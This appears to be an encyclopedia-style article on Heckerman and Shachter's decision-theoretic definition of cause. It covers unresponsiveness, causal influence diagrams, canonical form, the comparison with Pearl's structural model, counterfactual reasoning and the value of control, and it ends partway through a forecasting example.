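# Heckerman and Shachter's decision-theoretic definition of cause, and its use in the analysis of AI incentives

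## What do Heckerman and Shachter mean by a cause?

The decision-theoretic definition of cause starts from what a person can choose and what those choices could change, and it makes every causal claim relative to a set of decisions. Roughly, some variables cause an outcome with respect to those decisions if no change of choice could alter the outcome without also altering at least one of the variables. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), by David Heckerman of Microsoft Research and Ross Shachter of Stanford University, gives the fullest statement of the definition. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their co-authors later drew on this work to build a theory of the incentives of AI agents.

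The definition grew out of decision analysis, the applied discipline of helping people choose under uncertainty. Decision analysts had long drawn diagrams of how decisions affect uncertain outcomes, but avoided the word "cause". Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, recalled that the subject had been "taboo" in the field. In their 1994 conference paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, they attributed this largely to the lack of a precise definition, and they proposed one. They asked what people use the notion of causality for, and set aside what causality is, which philosophers had argued about for centuries. Their answer was that decision makers use it to identify which relationships will hold steady. If x causes y, the way y depends on x stays the same under any decision that changes only x directly.

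In the 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter described this idea using "fixed sets", the variables that have the same values whatever one chooses. They introduced the term "unresponsiveness" instead in a workshop paper of the same title in January 1995. They generalised the concept in a second conference paper, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), and kept the term in the journal article of December 1995.

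### Acts, states of the world and consequences

Heckerman and Shachter take their basic concepts from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. An act is something a person can choose. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. A state of the world is whatever determines every consequence once an act is chosen.

Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is bad. Breaking it into a saucer first avoids that risk but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet and may waste a good egg. The act and the state of the world, which here is the condition of the sixth egg, together determine the result, so the cook is uncertain only about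 the state.

A cook can inspect an egg, but in most decisions nobody can observe the state of the world, because it includes what would have happened under acts the person did not choose. For a smoker who can continue or quit, and who will or will not get lung cancer, Heckerman and Shachter distinguish four states: cancer only if the smoker continues, no cancer either way, cancer either way, and cancer only if the smoker quits. A smoker who quits never learns for certain which state was the actual one. In general, a problem with *a* possible acts and *c* possible consequences needs at most *c* to the power *a* states.

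Acts and consequences usually have several parts, so Heckerman and Shachter describe them with variables. A decision variable is one whose value the decision maker chooses, and every other variable is a chance variable. D is the set of decision variables, U is the set of chance variables, and S is the state of the world.

### Influence diagrams, Pearl's model and the stolen money

Decision analysts already drew such problems as influence diagrams, which are directed graphs without cycles. Squares stand for decisions and ovals for chance variables. A double oval marks a variable that its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) determine completely. The diagram may also have a utility node, which encodes the decision maker's preferences. An arrow into a decision means that the decision maker will know the variable at its tail before choosing. Each chance node has a probability distribution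 for every combination of its parents' values, and a missing arrow into a chance node represents a conditional independence. The arrows need not run from cause to effect.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked with causal arrows. In his structural causal model, which the 1995 article calls a "structural-equation model", each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. Each variable x also has an atomic intervention, a decision that either leaves x alone or sets it to a chosen value, and that affects other variables only through x. The model predicts how this decision would affect every variable downstream of x.

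Heckerman and Shachter did not dispute the predictions. They objected that Pearl takes the atomic intervention as a primitive, a concept that needs no definition, although nobody can recognise one without already knowing some causes. Suppose a modeller wants to know how considering oneself wealthy affects happiness, and someone gives a person a large sum of money but says it is stolen. The gift is an atomic intervention on wealth if the person does not care where the money came from. A more typical person would care, and the gift would then affect happiness directly as well as through wealth. So the modeller has to decide whether the gift is a direct cause of happiness before classifying it, but "direct cause" is the concept the model was supposed to clarify. Heckerman and Shachter also objected to the framework of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who take cause itself as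 a primitive.

Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) take up this worry in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, asking what justifies a careful decision maker in treating a real action as an intervention in a structural model. They find a condition that would justify it, but think the condition is often implausible.

### Unresponsiveness

To avoid the circle, Heckerman and Shachter build on a relation that mentions only acts, states and outcomes. Write X[S, D] for the value that X takes when the state of the world is S and the act is D. Then X is unresponsive to D in states limited by Y if the decision maker believes that, for every possible state S and every pair of acts D1 and D2,

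if Y[S, D1] = Y[S, D2], then X[S, D1] = X[S, D2].

In other words, changing the choice cannot change X without also changing Y. When Y is empty, the "if" clause holds automatically and X is simply unresponsive, meaning that in every possible state it is the same whatever the person chooses. A variable that fails this test is responsive, and nobody can observe it before deciding because its value may still depend on the choice.

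In the article's main example, a physician recommends for or against a treatment. The patient then takes it or not, and recovers or not. There are two acts and four possible consequences, so there are sixteen states. Six of them are enough to show how the definition works.

| State of the world | If recommended: takes it? | If recommended: recovers? | If advised against: takes it? | If advised against: recovers? |
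|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complier, helped | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2. Complier, hurt | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5. Defier, helped | no | no | yes | yes |
| 9. Always taker, recovers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10. Always taker, does not recover | yes | no | yes | no |
| 13. Impossible | yes | yes | yes | no |

Recovery is responsive to the recommendation, as state 1 shows. To limit the comparison by whether the patient takes the treatment, we consider only states where the recommendation doesn't change that choice. In states 1, 2 and 5 the patient's behaviour changes with the advice, so the "if" clause is false and the condition holds automatically. In states 9 and 10 the patient takes the treatment either way and the outcome is the same, as the condition requires. State 13 would violate the condition, because the patient takes the treatment regardless but recovers only when the physician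 recommends it. The advice would then have to affect recovery by some route other than the treatment. The physician in the example believes that state 13 and three others like it have probability zero. Given that belief, recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the treatment.

If a variable is unresponsive to a decision, it is also probabilistically independent of it, but the converse is false. Suppose a bettor calls heads or tails on a fair coin, and the person tossing it does not know the call. The probability of winning is one half for either call, so winning is independent of the bet. But winning is responsive to the bet, because whichever way the coin lands, one call would win and the other would lose.

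The connection is looser still when other variables are involved. Suppose half of a physician's patients are in state 1 and half in state 10. If the physician recommends the treatment, everyone takes it and half recover. If the physician advises against it, only the always takers take it, and none of them recover. So among patients who take the treatment, recovery depends statistically on the advice, even though the advice affects patients only through the treatment. Heckerman and Shachter claimed in 1994 that the limited relation guarantees conditional independence. They withdrew this claim in their 1995 papers, noting that a gene might influence how a patient reacts to both the recommendation and the therapy.

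### Causes with respect to decisions

A set of variables C is a cause of a chance variable x with respect to decisions D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no proper subset of C meets this condition. C may contain decisions, chance variables or both, but not x itself. Decisions have no causes in this framework, because the decision maker controls them.

In the medical example, taking the treatment is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. The definition is therefore broader than accounts that allow only interventions as causes, since the patient decides whether to take the treatment, which makes it a chance variable for the physician. The recommendation is also a cause of recovery, so an outcome can have more than one cause, and a longer chain contains more of them. The recommendation and the treatment together do not count as a cause, because either one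 is enough alone.

Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, a variable that no decision can affect is not a cause. Suppose a patient's genotype influences both compliance and recovery. Genotype stays the same whatever the physician recommends, so holding it fixed rules out no comparison between acts. Any set of variables that meets the rest of the definition with genotype included also meets it without genotype, so the minimality requirement excludes it. Genotype can be a cause only when the decision problem includes some way to change it, such as retroviral therapy. If the decisions are the recommendation and the therapy, then recommendation and genotype can jointly be a cause of taking the treatment.

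Heckerman and Shachter count this as an advantage. A person who cannot change genotype has little reason to settle whether it causes anything, and can leave some dependencies without a causal explanation. The therapy does not have to exist, either. Anyone who wants to discuss whether genotype causes disease can imagine a decision that changes genotype, provided they specify the decision.

Pearl rejects this kind of detour. In *Causation and decision* (2022), a reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, he wants to accommodate the statement that the moon causes tides without "phantom interventions" on the moon's position. He thinks knowledge of dependencies comes before any thought of intervening. The tides are a hard case for Heckerman and Shachter's definition if it is meant to capture ordinary speech or scientific explanation, but their aim was narrower. In 1994 they wrote that the definition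 is more for modelling actions than for explaining the fundamental notion of causality, and that recognising a cause does not benefit someone who cannot intervene.

Specifying the decision matters most when there are several ways to change the same thing. Heckerman and Shachter consider whether a person's sex causes breast cancer, and imagine changing it either by microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception or by a sex-change operation at birth. Someone may reasonably believe that the microsurgery, by changing the person's sex, could change whether they get breast cancer, and that the operation could not. For someone with those beliefs, sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the microsurgery but not with respect to the operation. We therefore can't judge the claim that sex causes breast cancer without knowing which intervention is meant.

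Two variables can also cause each other. In the coin bet, suppose one variable is whether the bettor wins and another is whether the coin matches the call. Neither can change without the other, so each is a cause of the other with respect to the bet. A little uncertainty makes the causation run only one way. If the person tossing the coin might refuse to pay, matching is still a cause of winning, but winning is no longer a cause of matching.

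By the same reasoning, the definition can count a side effect as a cause when the problem includes too few decisions to distinguish the two. Suppose that continuing to smoke always stains the fingers, quitting always leaves them clean, and this is the only decision in the problem. No two different acts leave the fingers alike, so the condition cannot fail, and stained fingers count as a cause of lung cancer with respect to the decision to smoke. Adding a decision to scrub off the stain fixes this, because a smoker who scrubs has the same clean fingers as a person who quits, and in some states only the smoker gets cancer.

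### Beliefs about acts not taken

The definition may only move the causal content into judgments about counterfactuals. To say that recovery is unresponsive to advice in states limited by treatment, the physician must already have a view on what would have happened to the same patient under different advice. Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge that no observation can answer such counterfactual questions, since a person cannot both quit smoking and continue. A basic assumption of their work is that these questions are easy to answer, and they report that in their experience decision makers are comfortable answering them.

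That reply rests on professional experience, and comfort doesn't indicate accuracy. But the reply is stronger than it seems, because the definition concerns what a decision maker believes. Two people who disagree about whether smoking or a gene is responsible for lung cancer will name different causes, and Heckerman and Shachter call both "correct" as long as each acts consistently with their own beliefs. Under this definition, the modeller in the stolen money example no longer has to ask whether the gift is atomic. The modeller can instead compare two acts that leave the person equally wealthy, one with stolen money and one with honest money, and ask whether the person would be equally happy. Answering still requires knowledge of people, but no prior understanding of the word "cause".

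Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, made a more fundamental criticism when he pointed out that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or test the assumptions that people make about them. According to Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, a decision maker needs only a probability distribution over outcomes for each available act, and then picks the act with the best distribution. The choice does not depend on how the outcomes of different acts would be related in the same case.

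A difference in rates can show that an outcome is responsive to a decision, but equal rates cannot show that it is unresponsive. Suppose that half of all smokers get cancer if they continue, and half if they quit. Perhaps the same half would get it either way, in which case cancer is unresponsive to the decision. Or perhaps half would get it only by continuing and the other half only by quitting, in which case the decision matters to every smoker. The observable rates are the same in both cases. A trial can therefore establish that a decision is a cause of an outcome, but the claim that one chance variable causes another also needs a belief in limited unresponsiveness, which rates alone cannot confirm. Heckerman and Shachter concede that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions under uncertainty. Their case for something richer rests on the need for counterfactual reasoning,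 for example in legal argument.

Later work has tried to tie causal beliefs to choices. In *Causality*, Schenone (2018) considers a decision maker who picks a policy that fixes some variables, then bets on the rest, which are left to nature. One variable causes a second if changing the first, with every other variable except the second held fixed, changes which bets on the second the decision maker prefers. Schenone proves that these preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when a unique graph without cycles represents them, with arrows from cause to effect. *Subjective Causality* (2024) derives a causal model, with probabilities and utilities, from axioms on preferences over interventions, so a modeller can test whether any causal model fits someone's choices.

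These results ground causal beliefs in behaviour, which the appeal to comfortable answers does not. They also exclude some cases that the 1995 definition allows. Schenone's first axiom forbids causal cycles, so winning and matching could not cause each other. Both results start from interventions that the theorist has already identified. Schenone's decision maker, for example, never has to decide whether handing someone stolen money is an intervention on wealth alone.

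## How can a diagram show cause, and how does this compare with Pearl's model?

Decision analysts use influence diagrams to find the act with the best expected result, and for that purpose an arrow only has to record a probabilistic dependence. One variable can depend on another without being caused by it, so an ordinary influence diagram doesn't reliably show causes. Heckerman and Shachter described a stricter kind of diagram that represents causes, and showed how Pearl's structural causal model corresponds to it.

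### Missing and surplus arrows

Suppose a diagram of the coin bet leaves out the coin and shows only the bet and whether the bettor wins. The diagram needs no arrow between the two, because winning is independent of the bet, even though the bet is a cause of winning.

The medical example has the opposite fault. Suppose a gene affects how patients react to both the recommendation and the drug, but the diagram omits the gene. Recovery may then depend statistically on the recommendation even among patients who take the drug, so the diagram needs an arrow to recovery from the recommendation as well as one from taking the drug. Heckerman and Shachter present this as an arrow without a cause, because taking the drug by itself is a cause of recovery. The example is imperfect, since under their definition the recommendation by itself is also a cause, as they confirmed in 2010. The extra arrow is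 misleading because it suggests that the recommendation affects recovery in some way other than through the drug.

Heckerman and Shachter gave a better example in 1994. A person chooses a diet and whether to smoke. In this person's view, smoking and a gene affect lung cancer, while diet and the same gene affect cardiovascular health. If the diagram omits the gene, it needs arrows from smoking and from lung cancer to cardiovascular health, because a smoker who escapes cancer probably has favourable genes. But as long as the diet stays the same, no choice about smoking would change this person's cardiovascular health, so smoking is not part of any cause of it. (Heckerman and Shachter admit that the assumptions are questionable and use them only as an illustration.)

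Heckerman and Shachter's first remedy was to check whether each variable is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by its parents, and to add arrows until it is. They called the result a causal influence diagram. This method adds missing arrows but does not remove surplus ones. Their 2010 definition requires a variable to be unresponsive to the decisions if no directed path leads from them to it, and unresponsive to them in states limited by Y if every directed path from the decisions to the variable passes through Y. Such a diagram is causal only with respect to its decisions, so an arrow between two variables that no decision affects may represent only correlation. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the same name for a diagram in which every arrow is causal.

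### Direct and atomic interventions

A fuller remedy required a definition of the interventions that Pearl takes as given. Heckerman and Shachter built one from limited unresponsiveness. Take some decisions I and some chance variables X. The decisions are a direct intervention on X if

1. every variable in X is responsive to I, and
2. every chance variable is unresponsive to I in states limited by X.

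The decisions can change each of their targets, and they change other things only through those targets. An atomic intervention on x is a single decision that is a direct intervention only on x. Its options are exactly "idle", which leaves x alone, and "set x to k" for each possible value k, and setting x always succeeds.

The physician's recommendation is a direct intervention on taking the drug. It isn't atomic, because some patients ignore the advice or do the opposite. A small payment for taking the drug could also be a direct intervention. A large one might not be, because the patient could spend the money on better health care and recover for that reason.

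A decision to give the drug without the patient's knowledge is a harder case. If the physician believes that the drug is effective and has no placebo effect, secrecy makes no difference to recovery, and the decision is a direct intervention on taking the drug. If the physician instead believes that the drug has only a placebo effect, a patient who takes it knowingly may recover, but the same patient would not recover after a secret dose. Recovery can then change while "taken" stays the same, so the decision is not a direct intervention, even though the physician does the same thing under either belief. The stolen money example raised the same problem.

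In *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, Heckerman (1995) considers two ways to make a car's battery fail. Emptying the battery fluid onto the ground changes other things only through the battery. Blowing up the car has the side effect of leaving it without fuel, so it does not count as setting the battery alone.

Some sets of variables cannot all have atomic interventions at once. One example is the pressure and volume of gas in an insulated cylinder with a movable top. If the top moves freely, a person can set the pressure by placing weights on it, and pressure is then a cause of volume. If the person instead fixes the top at a chosen height, this sets the volume, and volume is then a cause of pressure. Doing both at once is physically impossible because the top cannot be both free and fixed.

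### Mapping variables

Even after the physician has decided what to recommend, it is uncertain whether the patient will take the drug. Heckerman and Shachter separate this uncertainty from the effect of the decision with a mapping variable, x(Y), whose value is the function that gives x for each value of Y. In this example, r is the recommendation, t is whether the patient takes the drug, and c is whether the patient recovers. The mapping variable t(r) has four possible values, which correspond to four types of patient.

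| Value of t(r) | If recommended | If advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | takes it | does not take it |
| Defier | does not take it | takes it |
| Always taker | takes it | takes it |
| Never taker | does not take it | does not take it |

The physician may not know the patient's type, but the type and the recommendation together determine what the patient does, t. All the uncertainty about t is now in t(r), which the recommendation cannot affect. A state of the world in Savage's sense is the value of one large mapping variable, which maps every act to its consequences.

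The variable c(t) describes the response to the drug in the same way. A patient is "helped" (recovers only with the drug), "hurt" (recovers only without it), "always cured" or "never cured". A complier who is helped corresponds to state 1 in the previous section's table.

This second variable causes a problem when the recommendation is the only decision. An always taker takes the drug whatever the physician advises, so no act reveals what would happen to this patient without it. The state of the world then does not determine whether an always taker who recovers is "helped" or "always cured". Never takers raise the same problem, so the medical story has only 12 possible states, not the 16 that four types of compliance and four types of response would give. Heckerman and Shachter therefore allow a chance variable inside the brackets only when the decisions include an atomic intervention on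 it. The intervention may be purely hypothetical. They suggest a secret injection, assuming that there is no placebo effect, and note that physical force might not qualify because it could itself make the patient worse.

Mapping variables also give an equivalent definition of cause. A set C is a cause of x with respect to the decisions if the mapping variable x(C) is unresponsive to them and no smaller part of C has this property. The way x depends on C therefore stays the same whatever the person chooses. In an electronic inverter, for example, the mapping variable from input voltage to output voltage represents the state of the inverter. A decision that changes only the input does not change that state.

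### Canonical form

An influence diagram is in canonical form if every chance variable that is responsive to the decisions descends from a decision, and every such descendant is a deterministic function of its parents. Heckerman and Shachter give an algorithm that builds one for any decision problem in their framework:

1. Draw a node for every decision and every chance variable.
2. List the chance variables in order, with the unresponsive ones first.
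3. For each responsive variable x, find a cause C among the decisions and the variables earlier in the list. Add a node for the mapping variable x(C), and make x a deterministic function of C and x(C).
4. Assess which of the unresponsive variables, including the new mapping variables, depend on one another, and add arrows for those dependencies.

The third step can always find a cause. Two acts that agree on every decision are the same act, so x is always unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by the full set of decisions. Some minimal subset of the decisions must therefore have the same property, and that subset is a cause.

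Suppose the physician's problem contains the recommendation r, a hypothetical atomic intervention on taking the drug, and the patient's genotype g. Genotype is unresponsive, so it comes first in the list, followed by t and c. The recommendation and the atomic intervention together cause t, so the algorithm adds a mapping variable for compliance and makes t a function of all three. The cause of c is t, so the algorithm adds c(t) and makes c a function of t and c(t). The physician believes that the gene affects how patients react to both advice and treatment, and so adds arrows from g to the two mapping variables.

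The finished diagram has no arrow from the recommendation to recovery. It shows at least one cause of every variable that the decisions can affect, though not necessarily every cause. The arrows from genotype represent only dependence, and the physician doesn't have to decide whether the gene causes anything.

Canonical form generalises an earlier idea from Ronald Howard, a decision analyst who wanted to calculate the value of information, which is how much better a person could do by observing a variable before deciding. A smoker cannot find out whether cancer will develop before deciding whether to quit. But the function from smoking to cancer is unresponsive to the decision, so its value of information makes sense, even though nobody can observe the function completely. A test of how susceptible a smoker's lung tissue is would give some information about the function, and the function's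 value of information is an upper limit on what the test is worth. Howard canonical form allows mapping variables only from decisions, while Heckerman and Shachter also allow mappings from chance variables, such as c(t).

### Pearl's equations as a special case

In Pearl's model, the equation for each variable is

x = f(Pa(x), x̂, ε),

where Pa(x) stands for the parents of x in the causal graph, x̂ for the atomic intervention on x, and ε for a random disturbance. Theorem 6 of the 1995 article derives an equation of the same form from canonical form. It assumes that the decisions consist of exactly one atomic intervention for each chance variable, and that for every x, the parents of x together with x̂ are a cause of x. Then

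x = f(Pa(x), x̂, x(Pa(x), x̂)),

and f gives x the chosen value whenever the intervention sets it. The proof simply runs the algorithm, taking the variables in an order that fits the graph.

The mapping variable takes the place of the disturbance in Pearl's model. A disturbance therefore means the function by which x depends on its parents and on the intervention, and a modeller can ask whether two disturbances are likely to be related. An "exogenous" disturbance is one that is unresponsive to the decisions. Independence from the decisions would be too weak a condition, as the coin bet shows. The theorem turns judgments of limited unresponsiveness into equations, but it presupposes those judgments and so cannot determine which graph is right.

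Pearl also requires the disturbances to be independent of one another, which lets a reader find conditional independences directly from the causal graph. Mapping variables may be dependent, as when one gene affects both compliance and response to the drug. A modeller can also translate a canonical diagram into Pearl's form by leaving the atomic intervention on each chance variable idle, forbidding the idle option for each decision, and adding hidden common causes to account for dependent mapping variables. Heckerman and Shachter therefore claim that the two forms can express the same things, but that canonical form is more economical.

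### Counting probabilities

Heckerman and Shachter support their claim of economy with the genotype example, in which every variable is binary. In Pearl's model, taking the drug and recovery each depend on two binary variables, one of which is genotype (besides an atomic intervention, which adds no further mappings). Two binary inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from them to a yes or no. A probability distribution over 16 functions requires 15 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1, while the distribution for genotype requires one.

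In canonical form, each function has only one binary input, which leaves four possible functions and three free probabilities. The physician assesses these three probabilities separately for each of the two genotypes, making six for compliance and six for response.

Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, relax the requirement of independence by allowing "response-function variables", their equivalent of mapping variables, to depend on each other. Their model can leave out genotype and use a joint distribution over the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of compliance and response.

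| Model | Calculation | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's, with independent disturbances | 1 + 15 + 15 | 31 |
| Balke and Pearl's, without genotype | 16 − 1 | 15 |
| Canonical form | 1 + 6 + 6 | 13 |

Heckerman and Shachter's diagram requires less information than Pearl's model, mostly because it doesn't specify how the same patient would behave with a different gene. This omission doesn't matter if no available decision can change genes, but someone who later wants to ask the question must add a decision such as gene therapy and rebuild the diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) bases its theory of incentives on structural causal models with independent disturbances, as in Pearl's model.

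The advantage over Balke and Pearl's model is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that compliance and response are independent among patients with the same genotype. Without this assumption, the canonical diagram needs 31 numbers (15 for each of the two genotypes and one for genotype itself), while Balke and Pearl's model still needs 15. An ordinary influence diagram with the assumed independences needs the fewest numbers, nine: one for genotype, four for taking the drug and four for recovery. It is enough for choosing a recommendation, so the extra numbers are useful only for answering counterfactual questions.

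### Answering a counterfactual question

Suppose the physician recommended the drug, and the patient took it and recovered. Would the patient have recovered if the physician had advised against the drug? The answer must use what the actual case revealed about this patient.

Heckerman and Shachter answer such a counterfactual question by duplicating part of the canonical diagram. One copy of the decisions and the responsive variables represents what happened, and the other represents what would have happened under different advice. Both copies use the same deterministic functions and share one set of mapping variables, because these are unresponsive. Different advice would not have changed the patient's type. The physician enters the known facts in the first copy and the alternative advice in the second, leaves the atomic intervention idle in both, and calculates the probability of recovery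 in the second copy.

As an illustration that leaves out genotype, suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for complier, 0.2 for always taker, 0.15 for never taker and 0.05 for defier. Suppose also that, independently, they are 0.4 for helped, 0.25 for always cured, 0.05 for hurt and 0.3 for never cured. A patient who took the drug after a recommendation must be a complier or an always taker. If that patient also recovered, they must be helped or always cured, which leaves four combinations.

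| Type of patient | Probability before the facts | Probability given the facts | If advised against: takes it? | If advised against: recovers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier, helped | 0.24 | 0.46 | no | no |
| Complier, always cured | 0.15 | 0.29 | no | yes |
| Always taker, helped | 0.08 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| Always taker, always cured | 0.05 | 0.10 | yes | yes |

The four combinations have a total probability of 0.52 before the facts are known. Those in which the patient would also have recovered under the opposite advice add up to 0.28, so the answer is 0.28/0.52 = 7/13, or about 0.54. For a new patient about whom the physician knows nothing, the probability of recovery after advice against the drug is about 0.39. The probability is higher for this patient because the actual recovery makes it more likely that the patient would have recovered anyway.

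This answer depends on the mixture of patient types, which can't be worked out from the rates of taking the drug and recovering. The numbers above imply that 80% of patients take the drug when the physician recommends it and 25% when the physician advises against it, and that 65% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Other mixtures of types produce the same four rates. If no patient is always cured and 5% are always takers, the answer falls to about 0.06. If 30% are always cured and 25% are always takers, it rises to about 0.63. An ordinary influence diagram contains the rates but not the mixture, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

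Balke and Pearl make the same point with a story about a party. Bob attends 90% of the parties Ann attends and misses 90% of the parties she misses. Tonight both are absent. If Bob misses parties with Ann only because of illness or work, there is a 90% chance he would have come if Ann had. If the only reason is occasional anger, which makes him do the opposite of what Ann does, the chance is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he isn't angry. If only the attendance rates are known, Balke and Pearl calculate the highest and lowest probabilities consistent with them. If the probabilities of the response functions are also known, their method gives a single answer and is very similar to Heckerman and Shachter's.

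*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) makes the general point that a modeller can usually move all the randomness in a causal model into response variables in more than one way, and that every resulting model makes the same predictions about observations and interventions. Pearl assumes that one of these models is the true one, but data generally cannot identify it. Heckerman and Shachter don't need this assumption, because they treat the probabilities of the types as the decision maker's beliefs. Two physicians with the same trial data can therefore give different answers about the same patient, and further trials of the same kind need not resolve their disagreement. Heckerman and Shachter concede that assessing dependencies among mapping variables "can be confusing", and refer readers to Howard's method for eliciting the probabilities.

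## What is it worth to control a variable?

Besides the value of information, decision analysts want to know the value of control, which is how much a person would gain by changing a variable. A company can use it to judge whether better product quality is worth pursuing before it has a particular method in mind. Heckerman and Shachter's 1995 article discusses the value of information but doesn't define the value of control. Their 2010 chapter defines it using the article's concepts of an atomic intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value, and a mapping variable, which represents how one variable depends on others.

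### Early calculations

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), a 1990 chapter by the decision analyst James Matheson, and the 2010 chapter. Shachter's 1986 paper gave an algorithm that finds the best decisions directly from an influence diagram, without building a decision tree. An analyst could alter the diagram, solve it again and compare the two expected values. This comparison gives the value of information if the analyst added an arrow from a chance variable to a decision, or the value of control if the analyst turned the chance variable into a decision.

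Ezawa's *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (1994) reworks an example of Matheson's. A spacecraft can go to Mars or Venus and has a 60% chance of landing successfully on either. On Venus, success is worth 100 and failure −10. On Mars, success is worth 50 and failure 10. The expected value is 56 for Venus and 34 for Mars, so Venus is the better choice. Someone who knew the mission would fail would switch to Mars, so knowing the outcome in advance is worth (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10) − 56 = 8. Guaranteeing success is worth 100 − 56 = 44.

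Ezawa calculates both numbers from the "value of evidence", which is the change in expected value when the decision maker learns of a particular outcome. Here it is +44 for success and −46 for failure. The value of information is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and Ezawa takes the value of control to be the larger of the two.

Ezawa's method treats learning that something is true as equivalent to making it true. The problem appears when Ezawa assumes that a craft able to land on Mars has a 92% chance of being able to land on Venus. The method then values control of the Mars landing at 35.57, because success there makes Venus look safer. But suppose the landings are related only because both depend on how well engineers built the craft. Guaranteeing a landing on Mars then does nothing for a landing on Venus. The choice is between a certain 50 from Mars and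 an expected 56 from Venus, so this control is worth nothing. The 35.57 is the value of learning that the craft could land on Mars.

Turning the Mars landing into a decision gives the same wrong answer if the diagram has an arrow from it to the Venus landing. Shachter gives a simpler example in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, where a mission needs a full gas tank and a gauge shows whether the tank is full. A diagram with an arrow from the gauge to the tank can represent the probabilities correctly. But if an analyst turns the gauge into a decision, the diagram implies that moving the needle would fill the tank. The method is reliable only if the arrows run from cause to effect and the analyst cuts those that lead into the controlled variable.

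Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, extended and corrected the calculation. They treat observing and controlling as two ways to change the structure of a decision problem, and describe each intervention by its "purity" and "quality". A pure intervention, which Heckerman and Shachter call direct, affects other things only through its target. Quality is a number from 0 to 1 that allows for imperfect interventions. Matheson and Matheson warn that a perfect intervention may be worth a lot even when a slightly imperfect one is worth little, so an analyst who considers only the perfect one may give bad advice.

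### Do, control and revelation

Shachter and Heckerman define the value of control as the most a person should pay a hypothetical wizard to choose how a variable x depends on its parents. They contrast it with two other measures.

| Measure | What happens to x | Example: income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Value of do | An atomic intervention sets x to its best value, regardless of its parents | Choosing one tax bill that applies at every income |
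| Value of control | An atomic intervention on the mapping variable selects the best function from the parents to x | Choosing a tax schedule, with a bill for each income |
| Value of revelation | The decision maker learns that x has its best value | Learning what the bill will be |

Each measure is the expected value after the change minus the expected value with every atomic intervention left idle. (Shachter and Heckerman restrict the decision maker's attitude to risk so that this difference is also the most the person should pay for the change.)

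Ronald Howard suggested the value of revelation because atomic interventions are often cumbersome or implausible, and learning a variable's value doesn't require one. The value of revelation is hard to interpret as a price, since nobody can choose which value will be revealed. It also makes sense only for a variable that the person's other decisions cannot affect, because the person has to learn the variable's value before making those decisions. Ezawa's highest value of evidence is the same quantity.

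The tax example shows how much choosing a variable's value can differ from learning it. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of keeping a job that pays 100 and carries a tax of 30, and otherwise will have no income and pay no tax. Expected disposable income is 63. Choosing to pay no tax raises this to 90, so the value of do is 27. But learning that no tax is due reveals that the job is gone, which lowers expected disposable income to zero. The best news about the tax is that it will be 30, which raises expected disposable income to 70, so the value of revelation is 7.

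In this example, control is worth 27 to a person who cares only about disposable income, the same as do, because that person would choose a schedule with no tax at any income. Shachter and Heckerman, however, say that the value of control is different again. The values of control and do differ when the best bill depends on income. For example, a government that wants to collect 30 from people in work and nothing from the unemployed can do so with a schedule, but not with a single bill.

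If the person already knows their income, learning that the bill is lower is as good as choosing a lower bill, because they learn nothing more about the job from the bill. This is an instance of Pearl's back-door condition. Variables Y satisfy the condition for x if an atomic intervention on x cannot change them and if, once x and Y are known, the prediction of the value V is the same whether someone set x or it arose naturally. Someone who knows Y will therefore make the same prediction about V whether they learn that x has its best value, set x to that value, or choose a function that produces it. In the original problem the person does not know Y, so the measures can still differ.

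Finding the best function can take far more work than finding the best single value. With ten possible incomes and ten possible bills, there are 10¹⁰ schedules. But for taxes, the best bill at one income doesn't depend on the bill at another, so an analyst can optimise each bill separately.

### Controlling a forecast

The shortcut fails for variables whose purpose is to provide information. Suppose a company must order stock before it knows whether demand will be high or low, and the two are equally likely. Stock that matches demand earns 100 and a mismatch earns nothing. Before ordering, the company sees a forecast that is right 80% of the time, so it follows the forecast and expects to earn 80.

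An atomic intervention could fix the forecast at "high". The forecast would then carry no information about demand, and the company could expect only 50, whatever it ordered. The company would pay nothing for this intervention, and Shachter and Heckerman put the value of do at zero. Because the intervention lowers the expected value by 30, a value of zero assumes that the company can choose not to intervene.

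Control means choosing how the forecast depends on demand. There are four possible functions, and the company knows which one it has chosen.

| Forecast if demand is high | Forecast if demand is low | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | 50 |
| low | low | 50 |
| high | low | 100 |
| low | high | 100 |

A forecast that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the company can do the opposite of what it suggests. Only a difference between the two forecasts matters, so an analyst can't choose the best forecast for each level of demand separately. With the best function, the company earns 100, so the value of control is 20. This equals the value of observing demand directly, as it always does when the best possible forecast reveals demand completely. That requires the forecast to have at least as many possible values as demand.

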